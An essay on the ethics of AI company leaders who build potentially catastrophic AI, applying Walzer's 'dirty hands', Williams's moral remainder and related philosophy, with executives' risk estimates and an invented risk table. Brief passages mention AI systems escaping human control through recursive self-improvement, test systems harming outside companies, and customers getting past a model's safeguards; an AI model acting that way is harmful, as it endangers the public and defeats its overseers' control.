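# Dirty hands and moral remainder for AI leaders who choose lesser evils

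## What AI leaders say about the risk and why they build anyway

In moral philosophy, a person has dirty hands if they have done wrong in the course of doing what was, on the whole, right. Michael Walzer, the political theorist who revived the idea in 1973, had politicians in mind. Several heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems now describe their own work in terms that fit the idea fairly well, though they seldom use the phrase. They say that the technology could end in catastrophe, but that they build it anyway because the outcome would be worse if they left the work to others.

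Whether that is a good defence depends partly on philosophy and partly on how likely these people think a catastrophe is, what they mean by "catastrophe", and why they carry on. An "AI leader" here is an executive with authority over whether and how a company builds such systems. Most researchers at the companies are not AI leaders in this sense, but some have said in public, more bluntly, what their employers tend to say.

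### The odds that AI leaders give

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and then, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". His answer was broader than the question, because a future can go very badly without killing everyone. He also left no room for outcomes between the two, so his forecast is probably a rough expression of worry rather than a calculation.

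Amodei's later statements are more detailed. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was clear to Anthropic as early as 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons that threaten millions, or misbehave on its own in ways that could in extreme cases threaten humanity itself. The dates matter morally because they mean the company kept building while aware of the danger. When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, singled out this phrase from the usual warnings. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as a finance professor noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the phrase alone proves little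 about what the executives believe, though it does show that they were willing to put their names to it in a legal document.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has applied the same odds to a far graver outcome over time. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that in October 2024, while raising billions for xAI, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad". In July 2026 he told The Economist that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI and robots annihilating humanity, according to Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*.

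Google's executives have been more reluctant to give numbers. According to Axios, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, spoke in December 2025 of "catastrophic outcomes". His example, in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), was cyberattacks on energy and water systems, a much smaller harm than extinction. His colleague Lila Ibrahim signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 she would say only that the odds are "not zero" and that anything more precise is guesswork.

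At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the starkest recent warning came from Paul Christiano, a former head of its alignment team who joined the company's board and safety committee on 9 September 2026. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. If people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, Christiano expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him alongside better-known percentage estimates of the risk. He gives no overall probability, because his warning applies only if companies go ahead before solving alignment, which several insiders say nobody has done.

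These figures measure different things. Some give the chance that every human dies, others the chance that the future merely goes badly, and most have no time limit. They also rest on judgement, since there are no past superintelligences from which to compute a rate. Axios observed that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. The exact figure matters less for the moral question, because an AI leader who sincerely believes there is even a 2% or 3% chance of killing everyone already has a great deal to answer for.

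### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Executives' public statements may not reflect what they think. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but voiced fear in private.

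Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then backed him by name. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the risk above 10% within the next decade, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three statements. Hubinger and Coxon were both warning about future models. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* includes a passage in which Hubinger called the risk from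 present models low. He feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

Researchers had resigned with such warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, listed several such resignations, going back to Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, and pointed out that the more than 100 million views of Coxon's thread are not evidence that it is true. The confirmation by current staff counts for more, but it is evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, not of what AI will do.

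Some critics doubt that even the belief is sincere. They think Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The commercial interest is real. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that an earlier warning by Amodei also worked as marketing, but that this did not make it insincere. Coxon's own conduct does not fit the charge well. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share filing, thezvi made the opposite complaint, accusing the company of playing down the danger to sound like a normal business.

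Outsiders cannot settle whether an AI leader privately believes the warnings they give. The difficult ethical case is the leader who does. If the warnings were only salesmanship, the ethics would be fairly simple, because a leader who does not believe in the danger is misleading the public and cannot claim to be choosing the smaller danger.

### The argument for building anyway

Coxon, a critic, explained why people who believe this keep building. He wrote that people at Anthropic think no one else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Amodei has said much the same himself. In January 2026, he and Hassabis shared a stage at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis expected AI with the full range of human abilities in five to ten years. Amodei expected it sooner and said he wished he had that long. When the moderator replied that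 he could just slow down, Amodei said he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were "building the same technology at a similar pace" and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work that out.

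Amodei told the same audience that building such machines had been inevitable ever since people began working with fire, but that people can still choose how to handle them. He told the Council on Foreign Relations, when discussing Anthropic's founding, that if the technology was going to matter this much, "we really needed to do a good job of building it". The company's founders wrote similarly to investors in October 2026, in a letter quoted by Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They said they set up the company in large part to help the world gain the benefits of AI "and avoid its dangers".

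Taken together, these leaders argue that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one careful company decides, and that the outcome depends on who is in the lead and how they behave. They argue that a company that takes the danger seriously will behave better than those that would otherwise lead, so it does less harm by building than by standing aside. Every step is open to challenge, perhaps the first most of all, since each company that cites the others as its reason for continuing also gives them a reason to continue.

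OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), offered a somewhat different version in *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September in which he also wrote about the unease of watching machines approach and pass human intelligence. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he said that the strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly was "the need to build defensive systems against the dangers posed by other AI", by which he meant protecting infrastructure and defending against rogue agents. He also warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His version requires a company to be strong enough to protect people from whatever others build, even if it isn't first, though in practice it may need to be nearly first to do so.

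AI leaders also defend their work in other ways. Hassabis told the Davos audience that he had spent his career on AI because it could be the ultimate tool for science, and that a slightly slower pace might be good if companies and countries could coordinate. His first point is an argument from benefits, that the good AI may do is worth some risk, and it would apply even if no rival existed. Musk's remark of July 2025, that even if AI turned out badly he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", is hardly an argument. The argument from rivals raises the problem of dirty hands most sharply, because leaders who make it concede that the work is dangerous and defend it by comparison with something worse.

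Even those who make the comparison have other reasons for building. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Marks named commercial pressure as well as the fear of "less responsible" competitors. According to thezvi, Anthropic claimed in the share filing that it would lose to its rivals if it did not pursue recursive self-improvement, the process that Hubinger fears. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he sometimes sensed an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought helped to justify pressing on. He was also hopeful that American companies could agree on a slower pace, and some of them paused parts of their work in 2026.

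### Lesser evil, justification and excuse

A lesser evil is the least bad of the available options when every option involves serious harm, risk or wrong. For example, a tenant comes home to find water pouring through her ceiling from the flat above, whose owner is abroad. She can break down his door and shut off the water, or she can leave the door alone while the water ruins her flat and the one below it. Breaking the door is the lesser evil. A broken door is a minor harm, but the choice has the same structure as more serious cases.

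If the tenant says "I broke it because the water would have wrecked two homes", she is offering a justification, which means she claims the act was right in the circumstances. If she had instead misread the number in her panic and broken the door of a dry flat, she might say that she was frightened and the corridor was dark. That is an excuse, which means she admits the act was wrong but denies or reduces her blame. Now suppose the caretaker downstairs had a key. Then even breaking the right door was not the lesser evil, because she could have used the key. She has a good excuse if she had no way of knowing about it, but a poor one if she never thought to ask.

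The argument from rivals is meant as a justification, since an AI leader who uses it claims to be doing the right thing in a bad situation and does not ask for leniency. Commercial pressure is at best an excuse, because the prospect of losing money by stopping does not make it right to endanger other people. Coxon wrote that an attempt to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". The counterpart of the caretaker's key here is a workable agreement to slow down. If one was within reach, an AI leader who raced ahead without trying for it has lost the justification and must look for an excuse.

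The tenant is a poor model for an AI leader in one respect. An AI company that enters the race to reduce the danger becomes a source of that danger, whereas the tenant did not cause the leak and could not flood anyone by breaking the door.

### An invented case

The following invented case isolates that feature. Its figures are not estimates of the real risk. A cautious firm is deciding whether to build the most powerful kind of AI. If it doesn't build, there is a 12% chance that its rivals will cause a catastrophe. If it builds, the total chance of a catastrophe falls to 10%, but the firm's own systems account for 5 of those 10 percentage points.

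| Source of the catastrophe | Firm stays out | Firm enters |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' systems | 12% | 5% |
| The firm's own systems | 0% | 5% |
| Total | 12% | 10% |

The firm's entry cuts the risk from rivals by 7 points, perhaps because they copy its safety methods or lose customers to it before they can build their most reckless models. The firm also adds 5 points of new risk, for which it is responsible, so the total falls by 2 points. If a catastrophe happens after the firm enters, there is a one in two chance that the firm's own systems caused it.

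If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, reducing its probability by 2 percentage points saves 160 million lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.02). The 5 points of risk that the firm contributes amount to 400 million expected deaths. The firm's leader can truthfully tell the public that everyone is safer because the firm exists, but also that its product has a one in twenty chance of killing any one of them.

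The case assumes the leader's figures are right. If entry reduced the risk from rivals only to 7%, the total would stay at 12%, and the firm would have added 5 points of risk itself without making the world safer. If entry reduced the rivals' risk only to 8%, the total would rise to 13%, and the leader would have increased the danger while believing they had reduced it. These outcomes differ by one percentage point, while real AI leaders' estimates of the danger range from "not zero" to 25%.

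Even if the figures hold and entering was the right decision, it is unclear whether the leader should feel guilty about the 5 points, or whether guilt would be confused in someone who chose correctly. A second question is what repair the firm owes to the people it has put at risk and to those its systems go on to harm. AI systems under test had already harmed outside companies by the summer of 2026. The last question is who may hold the leader accountable, by demanding reasons and imposing consequences, when the people exposed to the 5% never chose the leader to decide for them.

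## Walzer's account of dirty hands

The leader of the cautious firm may have chosen correctly and still be guilty. Walzer (1973) raised this possibility about politicians in *Political Action*. He was responding to a disagreement between philosophers over whether a person could have only two options and do wrong by taking either. Thomas Nagel had suggested that this might happen, for example when only breaching an important principle will avert a disaster. R. B. Brandt thought it impossible, because enough careful calculation would always show that one option was right or that it did not matter which the person took. Walzer's view was closer to Nagel's. He held that an act of government can be exactly right in utilitarian terms, meaning that it has the best consequences overall, "and yet leave the man who does it guilty of a moral wrong".

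Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which the communist leader Hoederer says his hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer thought nobody could, and he used two invented politicians to explain why.

### A corrupt deal and an order to torture

One of Walzer's politicians is a man known for his principles, running in an election that he ought to win. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who controls votes, giving him a share of the contracts for building schools over the next four years. The candidate hates the idea. He puts off his aides when they raise it and refuses even to work out what the deal would do for the campaign.

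If the candidate merely finds the boss repellent, Walzer thought, his reluctance isn't very interesting. But he may have better reasons. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he would never make such a deal. He may suspect that he is tempted more by his own career than by the good the campaign could do. He may fear that such deals will leave him unable to achieve whatever made the election worth winning, or he may simply think the deal dishonest and therefore wrong. Walzer took these scruples as proof that the candidate is a good man, but still hoped he would overcome them. He wanted this candidate in particular to make the deal because the candidate knows it is wrong.

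An AI leader could have almost the same doubts. A company that wins staff and public trust by promising caution has supporters who expect it not to race. Its leader may wonder whether the case for building seems so persuasive because of the danger from rivals or because of the value of the company's shares, and whether a firm that compromises a little every year will still be cautious when it matters.

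Walzer suspected that his readers were rather blasé about political deals, so his other case is harsher. During a long colonial war, a politician wins office by promising peace and independence for the colony. He is sincere, has always opposed the war and bears no responsibility for it. He goes at once to the colonial capital to open talks with the rebels, but the city is in the middle of a terrorist campaign. He must first decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, the location of several bombs that will explode in apartment buildings around the city within twenty-four hours. The politician believes that torture is wrong "not just sometimes, but always", and said so often and angrily when running for office. He orders the torture anyway, for the sake of the people who might otherwise die.

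Walzer did not say whether the prisoner talks. He added in a note that even if the man deserves punishment, he does not deserve torture.

### Being guilty and feeling guilty

Walzer meant literally that the politician "committed a moral crime" by giving the order and became a guilty man. He contrasted the politician with a soldier described by St Augustine, who knows that his war is just but that killing is still terrible. The soldier is sad about killing that Augustine did not consider wrong. Sadness is not enough for the politician, because he has done something wrong.

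Utilitarians can resist this by saying that every choice stands alone, so that someone who weighs the alternatives in good faith may make a mistake but cannot commit a crime. Walzer answered that nobody lives like that, because people share moral rules and have to explain themselves when they break them. A utilitarian may then accept the rules but treat them as guidelines, summaries of what has worked in the past, which a conscientious person can break with some pride when the calculation favours it. Walzer replied that people rarely feel proud of breaking moral rules, and that they tend to offer excuses along with their justifications. When Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", he claims to be doing some good but also admits to being cruel.

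A subtler reply, which Walzer drew from R. M. Hare, is that guilt is useful because people who expect to feel it are less quick to break good rules. On this view, it is best that they feel guilty even when they have done nothing wrong. Walzer doubted that a politician who came to believe his guilt was merely useful would go on feeling it, since he would have no reason to. Walzer also thought that an innocent person who has done something hard deserves help in escaping guilt, and that a theory which encourages such a person to suffer is mistaken.

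Walzer used the example of a firing squad to separate guilt from the feeling of guilt. Some of the rifles hold blanks, and nobody knows which. If the execution is justified, this is a kindness, because it spares innocent shooters a feeling they do not deserve. But one of the squad might believe that the prisoner is innocent and have agreed to shoot for some overriding political reason. If his belief is serious, he knows that he is guilty, and the chance that he fired a blank does not comfort him.

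The companies building advanced AI resemble such a squad. If one of their systems causes a catastrophe, there may be no survivors to find out which company built it. On Walzer's test, a leader who seriously believes it is wrong to endanger everyone should take no comfort in that possibility.

A good outcome would not clear the leader either. Walzer considered the view that someone with dirty hands is justified only if the hoped-for result occurs, and replied that "history has no powers of absolution", partly because actual outcomes have many causes and may owe a good deal to luck. The invented case supports his point, since the world escapes catastrophe 90% of the time if the firm enters and 88% of the time if it stays out. Humanity's survival would not prove that the leader decided well, because humanity would very probably have survived anyway.

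### Machiavelli and the rules that still stand

Both of Walzer's politicians have to learn what Niccolò Machiavelli set out to teach rulers, "how not to be good". Walzer took Machiavelli to mean that cruelty and deceit remain bad even when their results are worth it. Machiavelli's founders of states do terrible things for their cities, as when Romulus murders his brother and Numa lies to the people. Walzer rejected the common reading that good results make such acts right, because a ruler would then only need to learn a new and more roundabout way of being good, and the lesson would not be disturbing. He made the same point about moral rules in general. When someone overrides a rule for a good reason, other people do not talk as if it had lapsed. Such rules "still stand", and the person who broke one has done wrong even if breaking it was the best thing to do.

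Isaiah Berlin found in Machiavelli two complete moralities, one for private life and one for rulers, with no common standard to judge between them. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, points out that a prince who commits himself to the rulers' morality would never get his hands dirty, because he breaks no rule that applies to him. She objects that duties also conflict within public life, so picking one morality does not remove the problem. Like Berlin's prince, an AI leader who thinks that ordinary morality does not bind people who change history would not consider their own hands dirty, though others may still judge that they did wrong.

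Machiavelli held that a ruler who does bad things must do them well, and that good intentions do not redeem bad things done badly. By that standard, if the cautious firm's entry turns out to raise the total risk, its leader has given up innocence for nothing. Walzer mainly objected that Machiavelli never described how someone with dirty hands should feel. He found more on that in Max Weber's portrait of the suffering politician, but preferred Albert Camus's assassins, who accept that they must die for killing.

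### How the threshold rose

In 1973 Walzer set a fairly low threshold for how much must be at stake before a leader may do wrong. He wrote that the candidate should make his deal or not "depending on exactly what is at stake in the election", and he thought it is often right for politicians to get their hands dirty.

Four years later, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer set a much stricter standard. He defended the Allied bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, although it meant deliberately killing thousands of civilians, because a Nazi victory was then a real prospect and would have been appalling. He called this situation a supreme emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains that he thought the emergency had passed by roughly the end of 1941. He considered the later raids on Germany, like the atomic attacks on Japan, simply immoral.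 In "Emergency Ethics" (2004) he explicitly connected supreme emergency to dirty hands, which he now ruled out "when anything less than the ongoingness of the community is at stake".

By that standard, neither politician in the 1973 article should have acted as he did, because the bombs threatened only some apartment buildings and the election mattered even less. But Walzer did not abandon the article. In *Dirty Hands Revisited* (2023), he answered some of its critics and restated the ideas he considered central.

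A threat to all of humanity far exceeds the threshold Walzer set in 1973. Many smaller dangers would also exceed it, such as the cyberattacks that worry Hassabis. The low threshold therefore hardly restrains an AI leader. Almost any disaster that a rival might plausibly cause would be serious enough, so the justification depends on whether building AI helps to prevent it.

The standard of supreme emergency is more demanding, but extinction meets it. Walzer wrote in 2004 that no imaginable loss is greater than the end of a community's way of life, "except for the destruction of humanity itself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises him for conflating the survival of a people with the survival of its way of life, since people under foreign occupation have often lived tolerably and sometimes flourished. This criticism does not apply to extinction, which would end both, but it does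 apply to the fear that a hostile state will use AI to dominate other countries, which is mainly a fear of losing a way of life. If an AI leader builds AI for that reason, it is much less clear that the threat is great enough to justify endangering anyone's life.

Walzer's wording suggests that even a 12% chance of catastrophe can count as an emergency, because he said that governments must take any available actions, "even immoral actions, that would avoid or reduce the risk", and a cut from 12% to 10% reduces the risk. But he said this to explain why no government may put the life of its whole community at risk, and the cautious firm does that when it adds 5 points of danger of its own. The firm endangers the same people it means to protect, whereas bombing German cities killed Germans and did not threaten to destroy Britain. This makes the firm's choice look cleaner than torture, since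 everyone's overall risk falls, but the firm could also cause the catastrophe it is trying to prevent.

When the emergency ended also matters. An act that was justified in 1940 was a crime a few years later because the danger had changed. An AI leader who had good reason to build when no rival would slow down needs a new reason to continue once rivals are willing to.

### Conditions that resemble dirty hands

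In philosophy, "dirty hands" describes only a wrong act that was also the right one to choose, though newspapers often use the phrase for any misconduct by the powerful. An executive who hides a safety failure to protect the share price has simply done wrong. So has one who builds AI in the sincere but mistaken belief that this reduces the danger, although a sincere mistake may be a partial excuse. The phrase also doesn't fit much of what people dislike in public life, because it is not wrong at all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a politician gives an important ministry to a competent member of a coalition partner instead of a better-qualified colleague. The colleague will be hurt and the politician may be sorry, but nobody has acted immorally. An AI leader who hires from a company they despise, or shares a platform with a rival they distrust, is in much the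 same position.

Dirty hands also differ from moral dilemmas in the strict sense. Eggert defines a moral conflict as a case in which a person has two duties and cannot fulfil both. It is a dilemma only if neither duty overrides the other. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must pick which of her two children the Nazis will kill or else lose both, and neither child is the better choice. Walzer's politician does have a better option, and gets dirty hands by taking it.

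Close numbers do not make an AI leader's choice a dilemma, though it may look like one. Even if the cautious firm's entry left the total risk unchanged, entering and staying out would not be morally equal. The firm should stay out, because by entering it would add danger of its own and achieve nothing.

A third comparison comes from emergency aid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jennifer Rubenstein studied aid agencies in refugee camps where armed factions exploited the food and medicine. The agencies could either stay and help to prolong the violence or leave and abandon people in desperate need. Many writers called this dirty hands, but Rubenstein preferred "spattered hands" because the agencies did not set out to harm anyone and the harm came from what other people did with their help.

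Her phrase fits part of an AI leader's position well. If a customer gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the company has contributed to a wrong that somebody else committed. The phrase fits much less well if the system itself goes out of control, because the company made the thing that did the damage and there is no third party like the faction that seized the food. Yet the leader did not intend the damage, whereas Walzer's politician intends to cause the prisoner pain and to use it. If dirty hands require intended harm, an AI leader who only risks catastrophe cannot have them. But the leader deliberately exposes people to that risk, and if the exposure itself wrongs them, the leader is responsible for that wrong even though no third party is involved.

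### What the dirt consists of

Philosophers who accept Walzer's basic idea disagree about what turns an ordinary moral conflict into a case of dirty hands. Michael Stocker thinks the act must betray or violate a person, a principle or something else of great value, not just cause harm. Stephen de Wijze adds that other people's immorality must have created the situation. For instance, the politician has to consider torture only because the terrorists planted the bombs.

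De Wijze's addition complicates the argument from rivals. The leader of the cautious firm can blame reckless competitors for the choice. But if each of those competitors is also building out of fear of the others, it is hard to say who created the immoral circumstances, and the leader may be one of the people who did. The argument from benefits fits the account even less well, because disease is nobody's wrongdoing. An AI leader who risks everyone's lives to cure diseases sooner could not have dirty hands on this account, however good the reason or grave the risk.

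That seems too narrow. Christina Nick omits the requirement and counts a moral conflict as a case of dirty hands if it involves "a serious violation or betrayal of a core moral value". Her definition can include risks taken for benefits as well as risks taken out of fear of rivals, if endangering people without their agreement is a serious enough violation.

Kramer, in *Problems of Dirty Hands as a Species of Moral Conflicts*, sets a stricter test in another respect. He holds that dirty hands always involve the prospect of evil conduct, including conduct that would be evil if the person had not faced a searing dilemma. Walzer's candidate probably fails this test, because trading school contracts for votes is corrupt but hardly evil. The cautious firm has a better chance of passing it. Someone who exposed 8 billion people to a 5% chance of death out of curiosity or for money would surely be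 doing evil, and only the danger from rivals could keep the firm's conduct from being evil too.

### Whether refusing keeps the hands clean

If building AI dirties a leader's hands, the leader might hope to keep them clean by declining to build it. On Walzer's account, a politician who refuses to order the torture "remains innocent", but he fails to do the right thing and may fail in the duties of his office.

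There are good reasons to think this. Whoever refuses tortures nobody, and the bombers are responsible for the deaths that follow. The people in the apartment buildings have a right not to be blown up, but they do not obviously have a right to be saved by someone else's torture. Similarly, five patients who each need an organ have no right to a healthy person's organs.

Other philosophers think that a leader who faces such a choice will have dirty hands whatever he decides. Their best argument against Walzer uses his own premise that a rule still stands when a politician overrides it. If so, the duty to protect the public must also still stand when he declines to act on it, and refusing leaves a wrong behind as well. Blattberg's *Dirty Hands* quotes Sartre's character Hoederer, who taunts a young comrade afraid of soiling his hands: "All right, stay pure! What good will it do?"

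The argument is strong against a politician who is already in office, but weaker against someone who has never sought office. Walzer thought that people probably have a right to avoid positions that could force them to do terrible things, which he compared to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. Both of his politicians had given up that right by going into politics. Giorgini (2023), in *Machiavellian Variations, or When Moral Convictions and Political Duties Collide*, concludes that politicians cannot escape dirty hands because they are responsible for the ultimate decisions, so anyone who wants to stay clean should keep out of politics.

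Bernard Williams described a choice much like the AI leader's. George, a chemist who needs work, hates chemical and biological weapons. A friend finds him a post in a laboratory that develops them and urges him to take it, because the job will otherwise go to a man who would pursue the research with alarming zeal. If George declines, he may leave the world slightly more dangerous, but few people would say he has weapons research on his conscience.

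Someone who could found an AI company and chooses not to is in George's position. In the invented case, this person passes up the chance to remove 2 points of risk. That is an enormous amount of good to leave undone, and others may fairly call the decision a mistake. But the person's hands are probably clean, even if they should have acted, because the danger comes from the rivals and the person never took on the job of protecting the world from them.

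The head of an established company is in a different position. By the time such a leader thinks of stopping, the company may have trained powerful models, drawn money and talent into the field and given its rivals a reason to hurry. It may therefore have helped create some of the danger that would remain after it withdrew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses politicians in a comparable position, who want to end an unjust war but may have to continue it for a while because an abrupt withdrawal would leave innocent people worse protected. An AI leader could argue in the same way for staying in the race to slow it down. The leader can make this argument honestly only if they are actually on the way out of the race, or at least trying to end it.

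An executive who stops building AI does not betray the public as a politician might, because the public never gave the executive the job of protecting it. The executive also has more time than Walzer's politician, who had one prisoner and twenty-four hours. A person who declines to build AI has years to work on safety, press for an agreement between companies or warn people about the danger. Someone who declines and then does none of these things has a weaker claim to clean hands than someone who tries.

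### The conditions applied to the cautious firm

Suppose that the cautious firm decides to build. Its leader has dirty hands if all of the following conditions hold.

- Every option carries a serious moral cost. The case plainly meets this condition, since the firm must either leave a 12% risk in place or contribute 5 points of risk itself.
- The people in danger have kept their rights. Eggert specifies that the victims in such cases have neither given up their rights against the harm nor lost them through their own conduct. This is plainly true here, as almost none of the 8 billion people have agreed to the risk or done anything to deserve it.
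- The stakes are high enough. The case easily passes the threshold of 1973. It probably passes that of supreme emergency too if "catastrophe" means extinction, but not if it means something much milder.
- Building is right on the whole. The invented case meets this condition only because it fixes the figures. For a real leader, who works from guesses, it is in doubt.
- No cleaner way exists, and the leader tries to create one. This is in doubt. The invented firm has just two options, but real companies may be able to agree on a slower pace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a plea of necessity "should ring hollow" if the person who makes it does nothing to change the circumstances.
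- The leader acts for the public good and not for gain. Eggert excludes acts done for personal advantage, and AI leaders stand to make fortunes. Walzer was more tolerant of mixed motives, and assumed that even good politicians want power and glory.
- The leader accepts that building is wrong as well as right. Several AI leaders admit freely that their work is dangerous. They seldom add that it wrongs anyone.
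- Building breaks a moral rule that still stands. This is the most doubtful condition of all. The firm tortures nobody, and if its systems never go wrong it may never hurt anybody. Its leader can only have dirty hands if exposing people to a risk is itself a way of wronging them, and if that wrong remains when the leader had good reason to expose them.

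## Whether a justified act can leave a wrong behind

Even if exposing people to a risk can wrong them, a good reason for exposing them may remove the wrong. Suppose each of the 8 billion people has a claim that the cautious firm not expose them to its 5 percentage points of risk, and its leader overrides this claim to cut the total risk from 12% to 10%. Some philosophers think nothing is then left of the claim. Others think part of it survives, and call that part a moral remainder.

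The argument for a remainder has three premises:

1. The act was right on the whole.
2. It breached a duty that the agent owed to someone.
3. A stronger reason can override a duty without cancelling it.

If all three are true, the agent still owes something afterwards, or something is still amiss. Philosophers who accept this conclusion disagree about how much it includes. Suppose a woman has promised to drive her brother to a job interview. On the way to his flat she stops to help a cyclist who is bleeding in the road, and her brother misses the interview. She was right to stop, but she may still regret letting him down, and most people would think her a little cold if she didn't. She also seems to owe him an explanation, an apology and perhaps a call to the employer. A much stronger claim is that she did wrong by breaking her promise, even though she was right to break it. Walzer makes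 this stronger claim about torture, though few people would make it about a missed interview.

A moral remainder may be fitting regret, a surviving duty to the person affected, or actual wrongdoing, and only wrongdoing would give an AI leader dirty hands. If only regret is fitting, the leader owes the public nothing beyond that regret. If a duty survives, the leader owes something to the people at risk, even if the decision to build was fully justified.

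A real leader may doubt that building AI was right on the whole, but that doubt does not reduce what the leader owes. If building it was wrong, the leader owes at least as much.

### Williams on the duty that loses

The classic defence of the third premise is Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", reprinted in *Problems of the Self*. He compared conflicts of duty with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Suppose a man believes that someone became a minister in October 1964 and that this person was a Conservative. When he learns that no Conservative became a minister then, he has to give up one of the beliefs, and deciding that a belief is false means no longer holding it. But a desire can persist after someone decides not to act on it. A thirsty but lazy man whose drinks are across the room may stay in his chair and still want a drink.

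Williams thought that a duty, like a desire, can persist after someone acts against it. Someone who ought to do two things but can do only one was not mistaken about either duty. Even when she acts for the best, she may regret not fulfilling the other duty, or try to "make it up" to the people she let down.

Williams argued that such regrets need not be irrational, even when one is sure the choice was correct. His example was Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Williams wrote that Agamemnon "lies awake, not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty", and that even if he accepted every argument for the sacrifice, only a glib moralist would criticise him for losing sleep over it.

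A critic could attribute the sleepless nights to a natural horror of killing rather than to a sense of duty. Williams replied that a person's distress at causing needless suffering and her belief that she ought not to cause it are hardly separate facts about her. He also pointed out that people regret breaking promises. This regret must come from a moral thought, since there may be nothing to be distressed about apart from the promise. Likewise, if the firm's systems hurt nobody and its leader still regrets the 5 points of risk, the regret can only come from the thought that people had a claim not to be exposed to it.

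Williams also criticised Hare, who held that a person facing a conflict should revise one of the principles behind it. The sister would replace "keep your promises" with "keep your promises unless someone is bleeding in the road", and the next such emergency would give her no qualms. But people may instead learn from a conflict to avoid such situations, because both duties apply in them. AI companies face the choice again with every new model. A leader who follows Hare could adopt the rule "do not endanger the public unless this lowers the total risk" and then release one model after another without unease. On Williams's account, each release overrides people's claims again, so the leader always has a reason to look for a way out of the race.

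All this relies heavily on what decent people feel, which is evidence but not proof. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. Many outweighed reasons leave nothing to regret. Someone who takes the train because the flight costs too much has no cause to regret the hour the plane would have saved.

In *Innocence Lost* (1994), Christopher Gowans offered one way to supply the missing step. He traced the duties that leave remainders to the value of particular people. Deliberation ends in one conclusion about what to do, but responsibilities to other people are not conclusions of deliberation, and they can conflict. The brother does not matter less because the cyclist needed help more. When his sister lets him down she fails a person, and Gowans counted this as a wrong even if she reached the right conclusion.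 The hour saved by flying belongs to nobody else, so the traveller has no one to make it up to. An AI leader could have a responsibility to each of 8 billion strangers, because a person can owe everyone the duty not to endanger them, even though nobody can help everyone.

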